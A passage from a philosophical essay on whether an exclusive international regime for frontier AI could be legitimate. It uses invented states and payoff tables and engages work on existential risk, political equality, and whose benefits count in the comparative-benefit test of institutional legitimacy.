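An exclusive AI regime also needs more than the legitimacy that Buchanan and Keohane describe. Many philosophers assume that a legitimate state may use force to make people comply and to keep rivals out of its domain. Buchanan and Keohane think this conception of legitimacy is too strong for global institutions, which generally do not use force or claim so much authority. But the exclusive regime exists to keep others out of frontier AI. So even if the regime passed all their tests, A and B would need a further argument to justify forcing C to stop.

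### Does the threat of catastrophe justify accepting less?

In the figures so far, having no agreement is worth 0, which may be far too optimistic. Suppose the risk of catastrophe makes having no agreement worth −100 to C.

| Expected benefit to C | Exclusive regime | Inclusive regime |
|---|---|---|
| If A and B try | 26 | 36 |
| Allowing for the chance that they won't | −37 | −93.2 |

If C must commit all its resources to one campaign, it now has a much stronger reason to choose the exclusive regime. The inclusive regime still counts against A and B's claim to rule, but its advantage if they try has halved, from 20 units to 10. If failing to reach agreement were worth −200, the two regimes would be equal, and below that the exclusive regime would be better. Its chance of failing is 10 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the inclusive regime, and this difference matters more as failure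 gets worse.

A grave enough threat can therefore justify accepting a less beneficial regime. This argument depends on the exclusive regime being more reliable, which C can ask A to prove, and not on A and B's refusal. It also assumes that a failed attempt at the inclusive regime would leave the world with no regime. If A and B could fall back on the exclusive regime, they would do better to attempt the inclusive one first.

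In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons give a philosophical argument for accepting less than political equality. They use Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be or which generation they will belong to. Such people would badly want to avoid human extinction. Porter and Gibbons doubt that democracies are always the best at preventing it, because voters are often ignorant or irrational and politicians who want to win elections neglect the distant future. They conclude that people in the original position would have a significant, though perhaps not decisive, reason to stop treating equal political rights as a requirement of justice.

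A could try to extend this argument to states by saying that if even citizens' equal right to vote is open to question, C can hardly insist on an equal say in AI governance. But Porter and Gibbons would give up equality only for the sake of safety, and in the invented case the unequal regime is the more dangerous one. They also stress that nobody knows which political system would reduce the risk most. So they think justice should allow experiments with different systems, whereas a permanent exclusive regime would commit the world to one.

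The threat of catastrophe may also strengthen the position of people who have been wronged. McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, asks why philosophers of climate justice say so little about extinction. He attributes this to their standards, which already forbid much milder warming, so extinction never comes up as long as everyone complies. But governments have not complied. He thinks the most promising way to bring extinction into the discussion is to ask what kinds of resistance the threat of it permits. Some activists argue that the scale of the threat justifies more than peaceful civil disobedience. One of them, Andreas Malm, defends letting down the tyres of high-emission cars.

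If we apply this to AI, the danger gives C a reason to settle for what A and B offer, but it may also permit C's citizens to resist A and B in ways that would normally be wrong, such as blocking the entrance to an AI company's offices or leaking secret evidence of its safety failures.

McLaughlin does not settle how far such resistance may go, and warns that appeals to extinction can look like a "blank cheque". He compares them to the argument, sometimes made for geoengineering, that the climate emergency leaves no choice but to gamble on a dangerous technology. A could likewise say that there is no time to include C, and C that there is no time to get A's permission. Each should have to show that its plan would reduce the danger and that nothing less harmful would work as well. Sabotaging a data centre would often fail this test, since it might disable the safety systems too. Excluding C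 fails it as long as including C would be safer.

It also matters who estimates the danger. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) criticises the dominant approach to existential risk as undemocratic, because it does not represent most people's values and suits elites who contribute to the risk themselves. A and B would be such an elite. They could justify almost any regime by predicting a bad enough outcome without an agreement, while building the systems that would make the outcome bad. Their estimate might still be right, so C should not dismiss it, but C has good reason to want one from someone else too.

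### Benefits for whom?

The invented figures include only the benefits to C. Karlsson Schaffer (2010) objects in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions* that the comparative-benefit test does not specify whose benefits matter. An institution that prevents irregular migration might benefit the governments of rich and poor countries but harm the migrants. A different institution might do the reverse, and the test provides no way to weigh one group's gains against another's losses.

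The same problem can arise for AI. Suppose the exclusive regime is worth 80 units each to A and B, the inclusive regime is worth 60 to each, and both regimes work.

| | Total for A, B and C | Total if there is another state like C |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive regime | 200 | 240 |
| Inclusive regime | 190 | 260 |

One more excluded state reverses the result. If we counted people instead of states, the result would depend on the size of each population. Karlsson Schaffer raises a similar difficulty about Buchanan and Keohane's requirement that democratic states consent, which does not specify whether India and Iceland should count equally.

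Buchanan and Keohane could reply that this matters less for AI than for migration, because everyone benefits from avoiding a catastrophe. Everyone does share an interest in safety, but interests can conflict over who gets access to frontier AI and a say in its rules. In this example, A and B prefer the exclusive regime because their gains in access and influence outweigh their loss of safety.

Karlsson Schaffer also complains that Buchanan and Keohane treat political disagreements as if they were gaps in knowledge. Their main remedy is to make institutions release more information so that outsiders can judge them better. More information would help to settle whether the inclusive regime has an 80 per cent chance of working, but A and C could know all the same facts and still disagree about whether A's lead is important enough to justify excluding C.

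These criticisms show that the test is incomplete, but they do not make it useless. Karlsson Schaffer suggests treating the conditions for legitimacy as a list of values to weigh in each case, and perhaps adopting the philosopher Bernard Williams's simpler principle that anyone who exercises political power must be able to justify it to each person subject to it. Williams's principle makes clear whose benefits matter, but it leaves open what counts as a good enough justification.

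Part of the answer can come from the comparative-benefit test. If A had to justify the exclusive regime to C, appealing to total benefits would not be enough, because A's gains do not compensate C. A would have to explain why C should accept 40 units when A could help create a regime that would give C 70. A's refusal to help would not be an adequate explanation, for the same reason that Cohen's kidnapper cannot justify the ransom to the parents. Evidence that inspections would fail if C took part might be adequate, and C could ask to see it.
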